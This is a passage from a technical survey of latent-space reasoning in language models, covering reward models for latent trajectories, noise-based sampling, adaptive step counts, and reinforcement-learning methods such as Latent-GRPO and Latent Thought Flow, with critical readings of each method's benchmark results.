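|---|---|---|
| Untrained scorer | 28.9 | 5.8 |
| Scorer trained on final outcomes only | 30.7 | 6.0 |
| Voting | 33.6 | 6.1 |
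| Scorer trained on each thought separately | 33.5 | 7.4 |
| LatentRM | 35.4 | 7.8 |

Coconut scored 34.0 per cent on GSM8K with one run and no noise. An untrained scorer picks more or less at random among the noisy runs, so its score of 28.9 per cent suggests that the noise lowers accuracy by about five points. LatentRM recovers this loss and adds another 1.4 points. You et al. also used LatentRM to prune unfinished trajectories in a beam search. This did about as well as Best-of-N on GSM8K but worse on GSM-Hard, probably because early scores are unreliable.

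Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, found an even smaller benefit. Their version of Coconut was right 31.1 per cent of the time with one noisy run. With 32 samples, at least one answer was right for 44.4 per cent of problems, but voting chose the right answer for only 32.2 per cent. Their best scorer reached 33.4 per cent, with 16 samples. They conclude that correct and incorrect latent thoughts are too geometrically similar for a scorer to separate them reliably.

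Their training data may also have contributed. They drew five trajectories per problem and kept one for each distinct answer, which left an average of 1.32 per problem. At least two-thirds of the problems therefore had only one trajectory, with nothing to compare it against. They also estimated each label from ten endings, whereas LatentRM used 128.

### Latent samples against written chains

You and colleagues compared costs on GPT-2 by counting decoding steps, with a direct answer as one unit.

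| Method | Cost | GSM8K accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, one run | 6 | 34.0 |
| Coconut, best of 4 | 24 | 34.5 |
| Written chain, one run | 30 | 42.9 |

They say that Coconut with sampling outperforms written chains while using less computation, but they compare Coconut's coverage over four samples, 46.7 per cent, to the accuracy of a single written chain. When both are measured by accuracy, the written chain is 8.4 points ahead and uses slightly more computation. Even eight latent trajectories, which took 48 units of computation, reached only 35.4 per cent accuracy.

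Latent sampling is also faster per candidate. Sampling and scoring 32 latent trajectories took 1.71 seconds per question, or about 0.05 seconds each. One written chain took 0.40 seconds, long enough for about seven latent trajectories. For written chains, You et al. report only coverage, not voting or Best-of-N accuracy. Coverage was 50.7 per cent with four samples and a compute figure of 120. Latent sampling therefore produces candidates with little compute, and could be the better choice where a program can check the answers.

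### Learning where to put the noise

The methods above apply the same amount of noise to every problem. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GTS*, train a small network to choose it from the current latent thought:

z_t* = z_t + μ(z_t) + σ(z_t) ε_t

The network predicts a shift μ and a noise level σ for each number in the vector, and ε_t is random noise drawn from a standard bell curve. The reasoning model's weights stay fixed. Because a bell curve has an exact density formula, the likelihood of a sampled trajectory can be calculated, and the policy gradient can be applied to it.

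For each training problem, GTS draws 32 trajectories, rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. A smaller reward term increases with confidence for right answers and decreases with confidence for wrong ones. The update then makes the noise that produced trajectories with above-average rewards more likely. A lower limit of about 0.135 on σ stops the sampler from removing the noise altogether.

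To see whether more noise produces better candidates, the GTS researchers measured how much the best of 32 trajectories raised the log-odds of the right answer's first token. If a probability rises from 0.5 to 0.75, for example, the odds triple and the log-odds rise by 1.1. The average gains for Coconut were:

| Sampling method | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Dropout, p = 0.1 | 1.09 |
| Dropout, p = 0.5 | −0.87 |
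| Fixed noise, σ = 1 | 0.34 |
| GTS | 1.84 |

With strong dropout, even the best of 32 trajectories was on average worse than the original. Fixed noise often produced more distinct answers than GTS but a smaller gain, so variety alone is a poor guide to how useful the samples are.

With 128 samples, GTS raised coverage on GSM8K from about 35 to 55 per cent for Coconut and from about 48 to 58 per cent for CODI. It beat the fixed methods with moderate and large numbers of samples, but with two samples it fell slightly below a single run without noise. The fixed noise may have been too strong for a fair comparison, because σ = 1 is above the range that You et al. recommend for GPT-2 and far above their range for Llama models.

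The learned shift μ could also explain part of the gain. Training moves it towards vectors that earn higher rewards, so it may correct the model's reasoning without making the samples more varied. Running GTS with the shift but no noise would test this. Wang and colleagues report only coverage for GTS, so its effect on the accuracy of a chosen answer is unknown.

### Scoring Huginn's trajectories

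Huginn needs no added noise, because its random starting state already varies its trajectories. In Latent Thinking Optimization (LTO), Du and colleagues draw 20 trajectories per problem and train a classifier, which they call a latent reward model, to predict which are correct.

LTO averages Huginn's vectors over all the output tokens at each of the 32 passes, and a two-layer transformer takes the 32 averages, in order, as input. For most tests, Du and colleagues trained this transformer on five trajectories per problem, each labelled by whether its answer was right. They drew 50 per problem for the programming test MBPP because it has only 374 training problems.

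The classifier's ROC-AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct trajectory higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, was 0.987 on SVAMP, 0.884 on GSM8K, 0.807 on MBPP and 0.671 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Guessing would give 0.5. The classifier did better when it received more passes, up to a point.

These scores are for finished answers, because the classifier averages over all the tokens in Huginn's output. Even when a score uses only the first few passes, Huginn still has to write every token first. When the classifier was given only the first ten tokens, its ROC-AUC on GSM8K fell to 0.742.

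#### The selection rule and its guarantee

LTO has the same kind of objective as the reinforcement learning behind *∇-Reasoner*, a high average reward less a penalty for departing from the original model. Here the reward is the classifier's score r, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best distribution multiplies each trajectory's original probability by exp(r/β). To sample from it, LTO picks one of the 20 trajectories at random and accepts it with probability

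exp((r − r_max)/β)

where r_max is the highest score among the 20. If it rejects the trajectory, it picks again.

If β is 0.1 and three trajectories score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their acceptance probabilities are 1, 0.37 and 0.02, so LTO chooses them 72, 27 and 1 per cent of the time. This randomness is meant to limit the damage from classifier errors, but it almost disappears when β is small. At 0.001, the lowest value Du and colleagues tried, a trajectory that scores 0.01 below the best has a 1 in 22,000 chance of being accepted, which makes LTO practically the same as Best-of-N.

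Du and colleagues prove that the procedure samples from the intended distribution. They also prove a bound on the harm from an imperfect classifier. If every score is within ε of the truth, where 1 is correct and 0 incorrect, the chance of choosing a correct trajectory differs from what a perfect classifier would achieve under the same rule by at most

√(4ε/β)

With ε and β both at 0.1, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would require an ε of 0.00025. Du and colleagues argue that a high ROC-AUC implies a small ε, but ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A classifier that gave every correct trajectory 0.51 and every incorrect one 0.49 would have a perfect ROC-AUC and an ε of 0.49.

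#### Accuracy at the same number of samples

The table gives Huginn's accuracy in per cent. Voting and LTO both use 20 samples. GSM-Symbolic consists of new variants of GSM8K problems, and LTO uses the GSM8K classifier on this dataset.

| Test | One run | Voting | Voting weighted by score | LTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 32.6 | 33.3 | 37.5 | 38.5 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 26.5 | 26.9 | 30.1 | 30.5 |
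| SVAMP | 51.7 | 51.1 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 50.0 | 50.4 | 50.9 | 51.7 |
| MBPP | 27.8 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 29.9 |

LTO takes almost the same time as voting, because the classifier needs only 0.08 seconds to score a GSM8K answer that Huginn takes 39.5 seconds to produce. LTO beats voting by 5.2 points on GSM8K and by 1.1 to 3.6 points on the other tests. Choosing the answer with Huginn's highest confidence score gave 34.2 per cent on GSM8K, so the classifier seems to detect more than confidence.

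#### Good trajectories or easy problems?

A classifier can have a high ROC-AUC without being able to separate right from wrong samples for the same problem. On SVAMP, Huginn's samples were all right for 486 of the 1,000 test problems, all wrong for 454, and mixed for the other 60. A classifier that distinguished these three groups but scored samples at random within the mixed group would have a ROC-AUC of about 0.998, higher than the reported 0.987.

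LTO's accuracy is better evidence, because knowing that a problem is easy doesn't help to choose among its trajectories. Subtracting the problems that Huginn always solves from each method's total shows how many mixed problems the method got right. Du and colleagues report the necessary figures for 16, 24 and 32 passes:

| Passes | Mixed problems | Right with one run | Right with voting | Right with LTO |
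|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 136 | 66 | 64 | 123 |
| 24 | 86 | 47 | 45 | 81 |
| 32 | 60 | 31 | 25 | 53 |

LTO chose correctly on about nine in ten mixed problems, while a single run was correct on about half. The classifier can therefore separate good from bad trajectories for the same problem, at least on SVAMP, although most of its high ROC-AUC could come from recognising which problems Huginn can solve. It may also rely on features visible in the answer's text, such as an incomplete solution. Comparing it with a scorer of the same size that reads only the text would show what the hidden states add.

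LTO had more varied samples to choose from when Huginn made fewer passes through its loop. On GSM8K, LTO scored 43.4 per cent with 16 passes and 37.8 per cent in a comparable test with 32, although the accuracy of a single run barely changed. Geiping and colleagues designed the loop to reach the same result from any starting noise, so the samples differ less as it gets closer to doing that.

#### Other subjects and ordinary models

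A classifier trained on one test usually helped on others. One trained on CommonsenseQA, for instance, improved results in mathematics. A single classifier trained on all the tests did about as well as the specialised ones.

Du and colleagues also applied LTO to ordinary language models, using the hidden states of successive layers in place of Huginn's passes. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

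| Model | Test | One run | Voting | LTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | SVAMP | 47.3 | 59.8 | 77.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | GSM8K | 36.8 | 52.9 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | GSM8K | 78.4 | 80.1 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | MATH | 55.2 | 55.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | GPQA | 34.7 | 36.8 | 49.0 |

The samples differ because each prompt contains a different worked example, drawn at random from the training set. This is closer to Best-of-N on written answers, with a scorer that uses hidden states, than to a search over latent trajectories. LTO does much better than voting with the same number of samples, but Du and colleagues do not compare it with a reward model that scores the text.

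*Latent Reward Steering* (2026) trains a similar scorer to rate unfinished reasoning in ordinary models. It gives every position in a trace the same label, based on whether the final answer was right. This takes much less compute than generating many endings from each position, but when You and colleagues labelled Coconut's thoughts this way, accuracy fell from 35.4 to 30.7 per cent.

### When more latent steps make the answer worse

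Coconut and CODI normally take six latent steps on every grade-school problem. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, a paper from November 2026, found that the later steps can overturn a correct answer. They ran a version of Coconut on ProsQA, where each puzzle is a graph of linked categories, and converted every latent thought into probabilities for the categories. They describe three overlapping stages, with these steps in their main example:

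- **Frontier advancement (steps 1 to 4).** The most probable categories move outwards from the start of the graph towards the answer.
- **Candidate organisation (steps 3 to 5).** Few new categories appear, and possible answers gain probability.
- **Answer revision (steps 4 to 6).** Probability shifts among the answers already present, and the right one can lose its lead.

Over the full test, categories further from the start became probable later, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Late revisions had little net effect because they corrected wrong answers at a rate of 16.1 per cent and overturned right ones at 15.6 per cent. The early steps mattered more. Replacing an early latent thought with the embedding of its most probable token considerably delayed the right answer, while a random change of the same size had little effect.

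#### Estimating the progress that remains

Let G_t be the probability of a correct answer if the model stops after t steps, and K the maximum number of steps. Chen and colleagues define the remaining progress as

Ω_t = max(G_1, …, G_K) − max(G_1, …, G_t)

Suppose the six values of G are 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. After two steps, Ω is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. After three steps, Ω is 0. Continuing to step six would lower the chance of a correct answer from 0.8 to 0.6.

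A model can't compute Ω while it is working, because Ω depends on future steps and on the right answer. Chen and colleagues therefore train a set of small decision trees to predict it from the latest hidden state, the model's confidence, and recent changes in both. They compare each prediction with a reference set, which gives a rank u between 0 and 1, and set the number of further steps to

a = (K − t) × (ρ + u − 0.5)

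where ρ is the share of the remaining steps that a problem of middling rank receives, and the second bracket is kept between 0 and 1. With K = 6, t = 3, ρ = 0.5 and u = 0.8, the formula gives 2.4 steps. The software rounds this at random, to two steps 60 per cent of the time and three steps 40 per cent. It makes the decision only once per problem.

The table shows accuracy in per cent with the full number of steps and with the adaptive rule. The step decoder is the extra training network from *SIM-CoT*.

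| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | MultiArith | Latent steps saved (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, CODI | 42.1 → 43.4 | 41.0 → 43.1 | 94.4 → 95.0 | 20.6 |
| GPT-2, CODI with step decoder | 39.2 → 41.5 | 40.0 → 43.5 | 91.7 → 92.2 | 29.0 |
| GPT-2, Coconut | 27.1 → 27.7 | 31.4 → 33.7 | 71.7 → 78.9 | 11.0 |
| GPT-2, Coconut with step decoder | 44.7 → 44.7 | 40.6 → 42.2 | 92.8 → 93.3 | 25.1 |
| Llama, CODI | 55.5 → 55.7 | 61.1 → 62.3 | 97.2 → 98.3 | 26.9 |
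| Llama, CODI with step decoder | 55.6 → 55.9 | 61.1 → 62.2 | 97.2 → 97.8 | 21.1 |

The two headline results, a gain of 7.2 points and a saving of 29 per cent, come from different models, and the model with the largest gain had the smallest saving. The MultiArith percentages are consistent with a test of 180 problems. If so, the 7.2-point gain is 13 problems, and four of the other five gains on that test are one problem each. The savings exclude the text of the answer, which the model still has to write.

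The predictor needs separate training for every combination of model and task, using problems with known answers. A simpler signal, the model's confidence in its current answer, beat the predictor in three of six comparisons with the same average number of steps, twice on SVAMP and once on MultiArith. The predictor won the other three, all on GSM8K, by 0.5 to 2.4 points.

Even a perfect predictor of progress would capture only part of the possible gain. With an average of 4.37 steps, GPT-2 with CODI scored 41.1 per cent on GSM8K using predicted progress and 42.6 using the true values. Choosing the best stopping point for each problem, which requires knowing the answers, would have given 47.0. Ω measures how much progress remains, but not which step will produce it or when a later step will undo it.

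#### Other ways to set the length

*LaTER* also found fixed lengths unreliable in pretrained reasoning models with no special training for latent steps. It ends the latent phase when entropy is high, because written reasoning still follows, whereas Soft Thinking ends it when entropy is low, because the answer comes next.

A model can also learn when to stop as part of its training. *Latent Thought Flow* gives a trajectory the reward

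R = V exp(−λC)

where V measures the quality of the answer and C the amount of latent computation. If C counts latent thoughts and λ is 0.1, a trajectory of eight thoughts needs an answer about 1.5 times as good as one of four thoughts to earn the same reward. *SLPO* (2026) first trains a separate output to decide when to stop, using the correctness of answers as its guide, and then refines it with reinforcement learning. The resulting model uses longer latent trajectories on harder problems.

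## Training models to take better latent trajectories

A model needs to learn when to stop only once, in training, and can then use that skill on every problem. Training can also improve the latent thoughts themselves, so that a single rollout does well without a search. The simplest version leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Amortized Latent Steering* (2025) computes one vector in advance, from the relation between hidden states and successful reasoning, and uses it to steer the model on every problem. The method was two to five times as fast as iterative methods such as LatentSeek, and at least as accurate as written chains and voting on GSM8K and MATH-500. But one fixed vector cannot adapt to each problem. The methods below change the model's weights instead, mostly through reinforcement learning.

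### Giving a vector a probability

GRPO compares the rewards of a group of solutions to the same problem. Each solution's advantage, A, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then raises the probability of a solution's tokens if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

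Coconut's latent thoughts are deterministic, so GRPO can't make good ones more probable. Eight solutions sampled for the same problem would share one latent trajectory and differ only in the text that follows. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes this problem in a model that reasons about chess, where GRPO's gradient reached the text after the latent thoughts but not the thoughts themselves.

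Policy-gradient training needs a probability for each latent thought, and random noise can supply one. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SLPO, which runs the network four times at each latent step, with different units switched off, and fits a bell curve to the results. For example, if a latent thought were a single number and the four runs gave 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, the curve's mean would be 1.0. If a trajectory that used 1.3 led to the right answer, training would move the mean towards 1.3. Across four models, SLPO raised accuracy with one run by 0.1 to 2.7 points and coverage with 16 samples by 1.0 to 4.3 points. *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026) avoids the approximation by using thoughts with an exact likelihood, so the policy gradient applies to them directly.

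Noise can also push a vector outside the range of inputs the model can handle. *SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier attempt to train a model that reasons with averages of token embeddings, as in Soft Thinking. That attempt added Gaussian noise to the averages, which can produce a vector that no mixture of tokens could. It also made it hard to determine which tokens' probabilities to change during training, because a vocabulary has far more tokens than a vector has dimensions, so many different mixtures give the same vector.

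Zheng and colleagues add the noise to the log-probabilities instead:

g_i = log p_i + ξ_i, weight_i = exp(g_i/τ) / Σ exp(g_j/τ)

Here τ is a temperature and ξ_i is noise drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which gives token i the highest weight g_i with probability exactly p_i. In the earlier multiplication example, "4" had a probability of 0.7 and "30" had 0.3. If the noise is 0.2 for "4" and 1.5 for "30", and τ is 1, the weights become 0.39 and 0.61. The next input is still a mixture of real embeddings, but in this rollout "30" has the larger share. On models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the method beat GRPO on written chains by only 0.13 points with one attempt, and by 2.19 points in coverage with 32 attempts.

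### Three repairs to GRPO

*Latent-GRPO* (April 2026) builds on this noise. It starts from Latent-SFT, a model already trained on written solutions to reason in mixtures of ten token embeddings. Applying unmodified GRPO to this model consistently made training collapse, which the researchers trace to three causes.

Every trajectory for a problem starts from the same question, so training on several successful ones can give the first thought conflicting targets. If one solution to 43 × 34 begins with "4" and another with "30", the model can learn an average that leads to neither solution. Written reasoning avoids this because sampling picks one token. To prevent the averaging, the method trains the first thought only on the successful trajectory that was most likely under the model. It trains later thoughts on all the successful trajectories, because by then they have diverged.

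Some noisy trajectories never reach an answer. The method excludes any solution that hits the length limit from the mean and standard deviation, and sets its advantage to zero. This keeps such solutions from distorting the comparison among the others, but it also means that the reward doesn't discourage reaching the limit.

The most important repair concerns the direction of the update. With Gumbel noise, the push on a token's log-probability is

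A (1 − exp(−ξ_i))

In a successful trajectory with A = 1, a token with noise of +1 gets a push of 0.63, while a token with noise of −1 gets −1.72. About 37 per cent of Gumbel draws are negative, so training lowers many tokens in successful trajectories. The researchers call this a misalignment, though it is what an exact policy gradient should do. The pushes average to zero over the noise, and there is some reason to lower a token that had less weight than usual in a successful trajectory. The problem may be that the pushes are lopsided, since no draw can push a token up by more than 1, but a draw of −1.5 pushes it down by 3.5.

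*Latent-GRPO* shifts all the noise above zero. Adding a constant to every score leaves the mixture unchanged, but the two pushes become about 0.92 and 0.39. The token with more noise still gains more, and none of the ten is pushed down directly after a success. The researchers acknowledge that the formula is no longer an exact likelihood. Without the shift, accuracy fell sharply and training eventually collapsed. Training the first thought on every successful trajectory did less damage, but it caused severe instability on harder problems.

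The table shows average accuracy (%) and average reasoning length (in tokens or latent thoughts). The easier tests are four sets of school word problems, run on a 1-billion-parameter Llama. The harder tests are MATH500, two AIME exams and GPQA, run on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 maths model.

| Training | Easier tests | Length | Harder tests | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, supervised | 52.7 | 63 | 29.9 | 4,798 |
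| Written, GRPO | 58.0 | 94 | 37.5 | 5,466 |
| Latent, supervised | 50.5 | 20 | 27.0 | 1,309 |
| Latent, SofT-GRPO | 50.7 | 20 | 24.4 | 1,491 |
| Latent, Latent-GRPO | 58.3 | 21 | 41.7 | 1,649 |

Latent-GRPO scored 7.9 points higher than its supervised starting point on the easier tests and 14.8 points higher on the harder ones. It scored about the same as GRPO on written chains on the easier tests and 4.3 points higher on the harder ones, with reasoning 3.3 times shorter. Both methods started from the same base model and matched data. Most latent methods do much worse against written reasoning.

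However, the written baseline may be weaker than it could be. On the easier problems, its GRPO run collapsed during training. On the harder tests, more than half of the latent model's 4.3-point lead comes from AIME 2024, where it scored 26.6 per cent and the written model scored 16.6, a difference of about three problems. Written solutions to that exam averaged 7,500 tokens, close to the training limit of 8,192, so some may have been cut off. On GPQA, the written model led by 1.6 points.

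Adding noise at test time lowered Latent-GRPO's accuracy on a single attempt at the AIME exams but made its attempts more varied. With 64 attempts, it solved up to 50 per cent of AIME 2024 problems at least once, compared with 23.3 per cent for the model that wrote out its reasoning.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

GRPO trains a model to maximise its average reward, which can concentrate the model on one kind of trajectory. *Latent Thought Flow* instead trains the model to sample each trajectory in proportion to its reward. If two trajectories earn rewards of 2 and 1, the model should produce the first twice as often. The reward favours correct answers and short trajectories. The network predicts the mean and spread of a normal distribution and samples each thought from it, so the thought's probability density q is known.

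As with energies, exact probabilities would require a total that no one can compute, so the method compares points along the same trajectory instead. Let s_t be the state after t thoughts, R(s_t) the reward for stopping there and answering, and π(s_t) the model's probability of stopping. The flow through the state is

F(s_t) = R(s_t) / π(s_t)

and the sampler is correct when, for every earlier state s_i and later state s_j,

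F(s_i) × Π (1 − π(s_t)) q(z_(t+1) | s_t) = F(s_j), multiplied over t from i to j − 1

Training takes the logarithm of both sides and penalises the squared difference for every pair of points. This is called subtrajectory balance.

Suppose the model can stop after one thought, for a reward of 1, or after two, for a reward of 1.5. It must stop after two, and there is only one possible second thought, so q is 1. If it stops after the first thought half the time, the left side is (1/0.5) × 0.5 = 1, which is less than the 1.5 on the right. If it stops there 40 per cent of the time, the left side is (1/0.4) × 0.6 = 1.5, which equals the right. The model then stops after two thoughts the other 60 per cent of the time, so the probability of stopping at each point is proportional to its reward. Because the software can check an answer at every stopping point, each thought gets its own feedback.

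With a 1-billion-parameter Llama, subtrajectory balance averaged 59.7 per cent on three tests, using 1.9 thoughts per problem. Enforcing the balance only between neighbouring states gave 56.0 per cent with 7.3 thoughts, and enforcing it only over whole trajectories gave 56.8 per cent with 7.5. GRPO with the same reward scored 47.5 per cent with 12.3 thoughts, but that comparison is less fair because the GRPO version, unlike the others, also dropped the losses that train the model to produce the known answer and to keep its thoughts close to written solutions.

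*Latent Thought Flow*'s lead over other approaches depends on weak baselines. It scored 37.1 per cent on GSM8K, against 15.7 per cent for a written-chain baseline that used prompting alone. In the *Latent-GRPO* experiments, a model of the same size fine-tuned on written solutions scored 49.5 per cent. Another baseline, CODI, scored 13.3 per cent in the *Latent Thought Flow* comparison but 55.2 per cent in tests by You and colleagues.

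*Latent Path Exploration via Potential-Guided Subtrajectory Balance* (Zeng and Zhang, October 2026) changed how training rates an unfinished trajectory. The model may give the right answer a high probability because of the question alone, so a high probability is weak evidence that the latest thought helped. Zeng and Zhang therefore replace that thought with one from a different question and measure how much the right answer's average log-probability falls. In the pens problem, a vector would earn no credit if it made "33" no more likely than a vector from an unrelated problem did.

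On GSM8K with GPT-2, coverage rose from 28 per cent with one sample to 53 per cent with 32. Removing subtrajectory balance reduced the 32-sample figure to 44 per cent, and replacing the comparison with plain answer probability reduced it to 50 per cent. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the method's single-run accuracy was 34.1 per cent, lower than the 50.1 per cent for CODI and 52.4 per cent for fine-tuned written chains.

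### Several answers for each trajectory

A single answer is a noisy measure of the latent trajectory behind it. A good trajectory can lead to a badly sampled answer, and a poor one can get lucky. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Thought Credit*, hold each trajectory fixed, sample several answers from it and average their rewards:

μ_i = (1/M) Σ r_ij, summed over M answers j

Training adjusts how the model produces latent thoughts based on how μ_i compares with the other trajectories' averages, and how it produces answer tokens based on the reward of each answer. An extra loss pulls the model's noise-free thoughts towards those of the best trajectories.

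Suppose one trajectory leads to the right answer 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. With one answer sampled from each, the better trajectory scores higher only 36 per cent of the time, and the two tie 48 per cent of the time. With four answers from each, the better one scores higher 59 per cent of the time.

In the main experiments, the method sampled two trajectories per problem and four answers from each. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it averaged 70.2 per cent on five tests, compared with 68.5 for GRPO on written chains and 69.3 for HRPO, an earlier latent method. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 75.3 per cent, compared with 68.5 for GRPO and 74.1 for HRPO, and scored highest on three of the five tests. GRPO's low average with the larger model is due in large part to one science test, where it scored 61 per cent, 21 points below the smaller model's score.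 Without that test, the new method's lead over GRPO falls from 6.8 to 3.2 points.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how much the choice of trajectory affects correctness. They drew four trajectories for each of 256 problems and 40 answers from each trajectory. Correctness varied 1.5 times as much among answers from one trajectory as between trajectories before training, and 13 times as much after. Even with eight answers from each, comparing two of the trained model's trajectories gave the wrong order 44 per cent of the time (counting a tie as half an error), compared with 50 per cent by chance. Either the trajectories had become about equally good or the answer had come to depend less on which one the model took. In both cases, reinforcement learning has little difference between trajectories to learn from.

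### Repairing failed text in a latent space

All the methods so far learn from trajectories the model can already sample. As with written chains, GRPO gets no training signal from a problem on which every sample fails. *LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues, June 2026) uses a latent search to turn such failures into training examples for a model that reasons in text.

The method takes the first 80 per cent of a failed solution and treats its input embeddings E as variables. With the model's weights fixed, it adjusts them to reduce

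L = log p(c | x, E) − α log p(y | x, E) − β log p(r | x, E)

where c is the rest of the failed solution, y is the known answer and r is the original text of the part it is adjusting. In the pens example, the first term makes the ending "45 − 9 = 36" less likely, the second makes 33 more likely, and the third keeps the vectors close to readable text.

An unrestricted search could cheat by storing "33" in the vectors without repairing the reasoning. Each update therefore moves a vector towards a real token embedding v, the one that promises the largest reduction in loss:

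E_j ← (1 − γ) E_j + γ v_j

The search takes ten steps, with a step size γ that starts at 0.1 and shrinks. The model then writes a new ending from the adjusted vectors. If the answer is right, the software replaces each vector with the closest token and adds the whole text to the training data.

About 40 per cent of the problems that ordinary sampling had failed to solve now had at least one correct solution. The restriction on the vectors was essential to prevent drift. When Guo and colleagues removed it, drift spoiled the training data, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage with 32 attempts fell from 53.5 to 26.1 per cent, below the 46.7 per cent it had before training.

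With these step sizes, the original embedding still makes up at least 66 per cent of every vector after ten steps, so most vectors probably turn back into the tokens they came from. The resulting text may then contain the original mistake followed by a correction. That would fit Guo and colleagues' observation that the revised solutions were longer and often included remarks such as "wait, let me reconsider". However, the new ending may not follow from the text before it, because the model generated it from the vectors, not from the tokens that replace them.

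They trained two models, each on only the problems it had failed 32 times. The table shows average accuracy with one attempt and coverage with 32 attempts, in per cent, on four mathematics tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion: 1 attempt | 32 attempts | Qwen3, 8 billion: 1 attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 46.7 | 18.2 | 64.4 |
| GRPO, 8 samples | 14.7 | 44.8 | 19.4 | 62.8 |
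| GRPO, 16 samples | 17.7 | 50.7 | 21.0 | 58.9 |
| GRPO with LatentRevise | 18.1 | 53.5 | 22.6 | 65.1 |

The latent search improves on GRPO with 16 samples by only 0.4 and 1.6 points for one attempt, but by more for coverage. Training the smaller model took 7.2 hours with the latent search, 9.6 hours with 16-sample GRPO and 5.8 hours with eight-sample GRPO. The latent search uses the right answers to construct solutions, whereas GRPO uses them only to check solutions. A simpler way to construct solutions from the answers would be to show the model each answer, ask it for a solution and train on the solutions that reach that answer. The nearest comparison in the paper is a method in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the answer, and it left both models worse than before training.

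### Known answers and a training run

Test-time search methods such as LatentSeek and LTPO can work on a problem nobody has solved, because the model supplies the score. The reinforcement learning methods need thousands of training problems with answers that a program can check, which is why nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics and multiple-choice questions. After training, the model can work without these answers, but some of the training tools still need them. Zeng and Zhang point out that their rating of unfinished trajectories requires the right answer, so it cannot help choose among samples on a new problem.

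Most of these methods also need written solutions at the start to teach the model a usable latent space, though this requirement is not always strict. When *Latent Thought Flow* removed the loss based on written solutions, average accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, although the trajectories grew from 1.9 to 2.8 thoughts.

Training can take a lot of compute, and each new base model needs its own run. Zeng and Zhang report 6.9 GPU-hours for each pass through the training data, compared with 3.7 for Coconut. Training this way makes sense when a model will face many similar problems, and it does not rule out searching afterwards. Sampling ten trajectories per problem instead of one raised the average accuracy of *Latent Thought Flow* from 59.7 to 62.1 per cent.

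## Whether latent thoughts carry out step-by-step reasoning

Searching over latent trajectories makes sense only if the answer depends on them. Hao and colleagues made the stronger claim that Coconut's vectors carry out a breadth-first search, exploring every branch of a problem one level at a time instead of following one branch to its end. A network can work this way in theory. Researchers have tested whether trained models do by removing, swapping or corrupting the vectors and checking whether the answers change.

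### How superposition could save steps

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) analysed the general form of the puzzle about Tom and the lempus in *Reasoning by Superposition*. The network receives a list of one-way links between points, a starting point and two possible destinations. Exactly one destination is reachable from the start, and the network has to pick it.

They prove that a transformer with only two layers can solve every such problem up to a fixed size with about D latent thoughts. D is the graph's diameter, the largest number of links on any shortest route between two points. In the proof, each thought is a superposition of all the points reached so far:

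z_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v, summed over all points v in V_c

Here V_c is the set of points within c links of the start, |V_c| is the number of points in that set, and u_v is the embedding of point v. Suppose Tom is a terpus and a yumpus, every terpus is a brimpus, every brimpus is a lempus, and "yumpus" has no outgoing links. Then z_1 is (u_Tom + u_terpus + u_yumpus)/√3, and z_3 includes the embeddings of all five names.

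The first layer copies both ends of each link to one position. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link that starts at a point it contains and adds the point where that link ends. A threshold then removes stray signals and gives the remaining points equal weight. To answer, the network takes the dot product of z_3 with each of the two candidates, which is 1/√5 (about 0.45) for "lempus" and 0 for "scrompus".

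The proof assumes that every point has its own token and that the embeddings of different tokens are at right angles, so the vectors need at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. For written chains in a transformer of fixed depth, the best method known takes on the order of n² steps for n points. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that no one has proved that written chains need that many.

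The proof uses weights chosen by hand, but training produced something similar. A two-layer model trained from scratch with Coconut solved nearly all of a set of ProsQA puzzles, while a 12-layer model with written chains solved 83 per cent. At the first latent step, the average attention score was 2.12 for links from points the model could already reach and 0.04 for other links. By the fourth step, attention had concentrated on the route to the answer. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) uses the same graph problem to study how training produces such mixtures.

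### Parallel and sequential problems

In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) consider any calculation that breaks down into a network of simple operations. A written chain can perform one operation per step, so its length grows with the number of operations. In one step, latent thoughts can perform every operation whose inputs are ready, so the number of steps grows only with the network's depth, which is the length of the longest sequence of operations that each need the previous one's result.

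Adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because four additions can happen at once, then two, then one. The pens problem has two operations, and the subtraction needs the result of the multiplication. Its depth is therefore also two, so latent reasoning saves no steps.

The theorem allows a different network for each input size, and the latent network has to grow with the number of operations. Xu and Sato also prove that a written chain with (log n)^k steps, for an input of length n, can solve only problems that circuits of depth (log n)^(k−1) can solve. Latent thoughts with the same number of steps can solve exactly the problems that circuits of depth (log n)^k can solve. Latent reasoning is therefore strictly more powerful for this number of steps if deeper circuits can solve more problems, a standard assumption that no one has proved.

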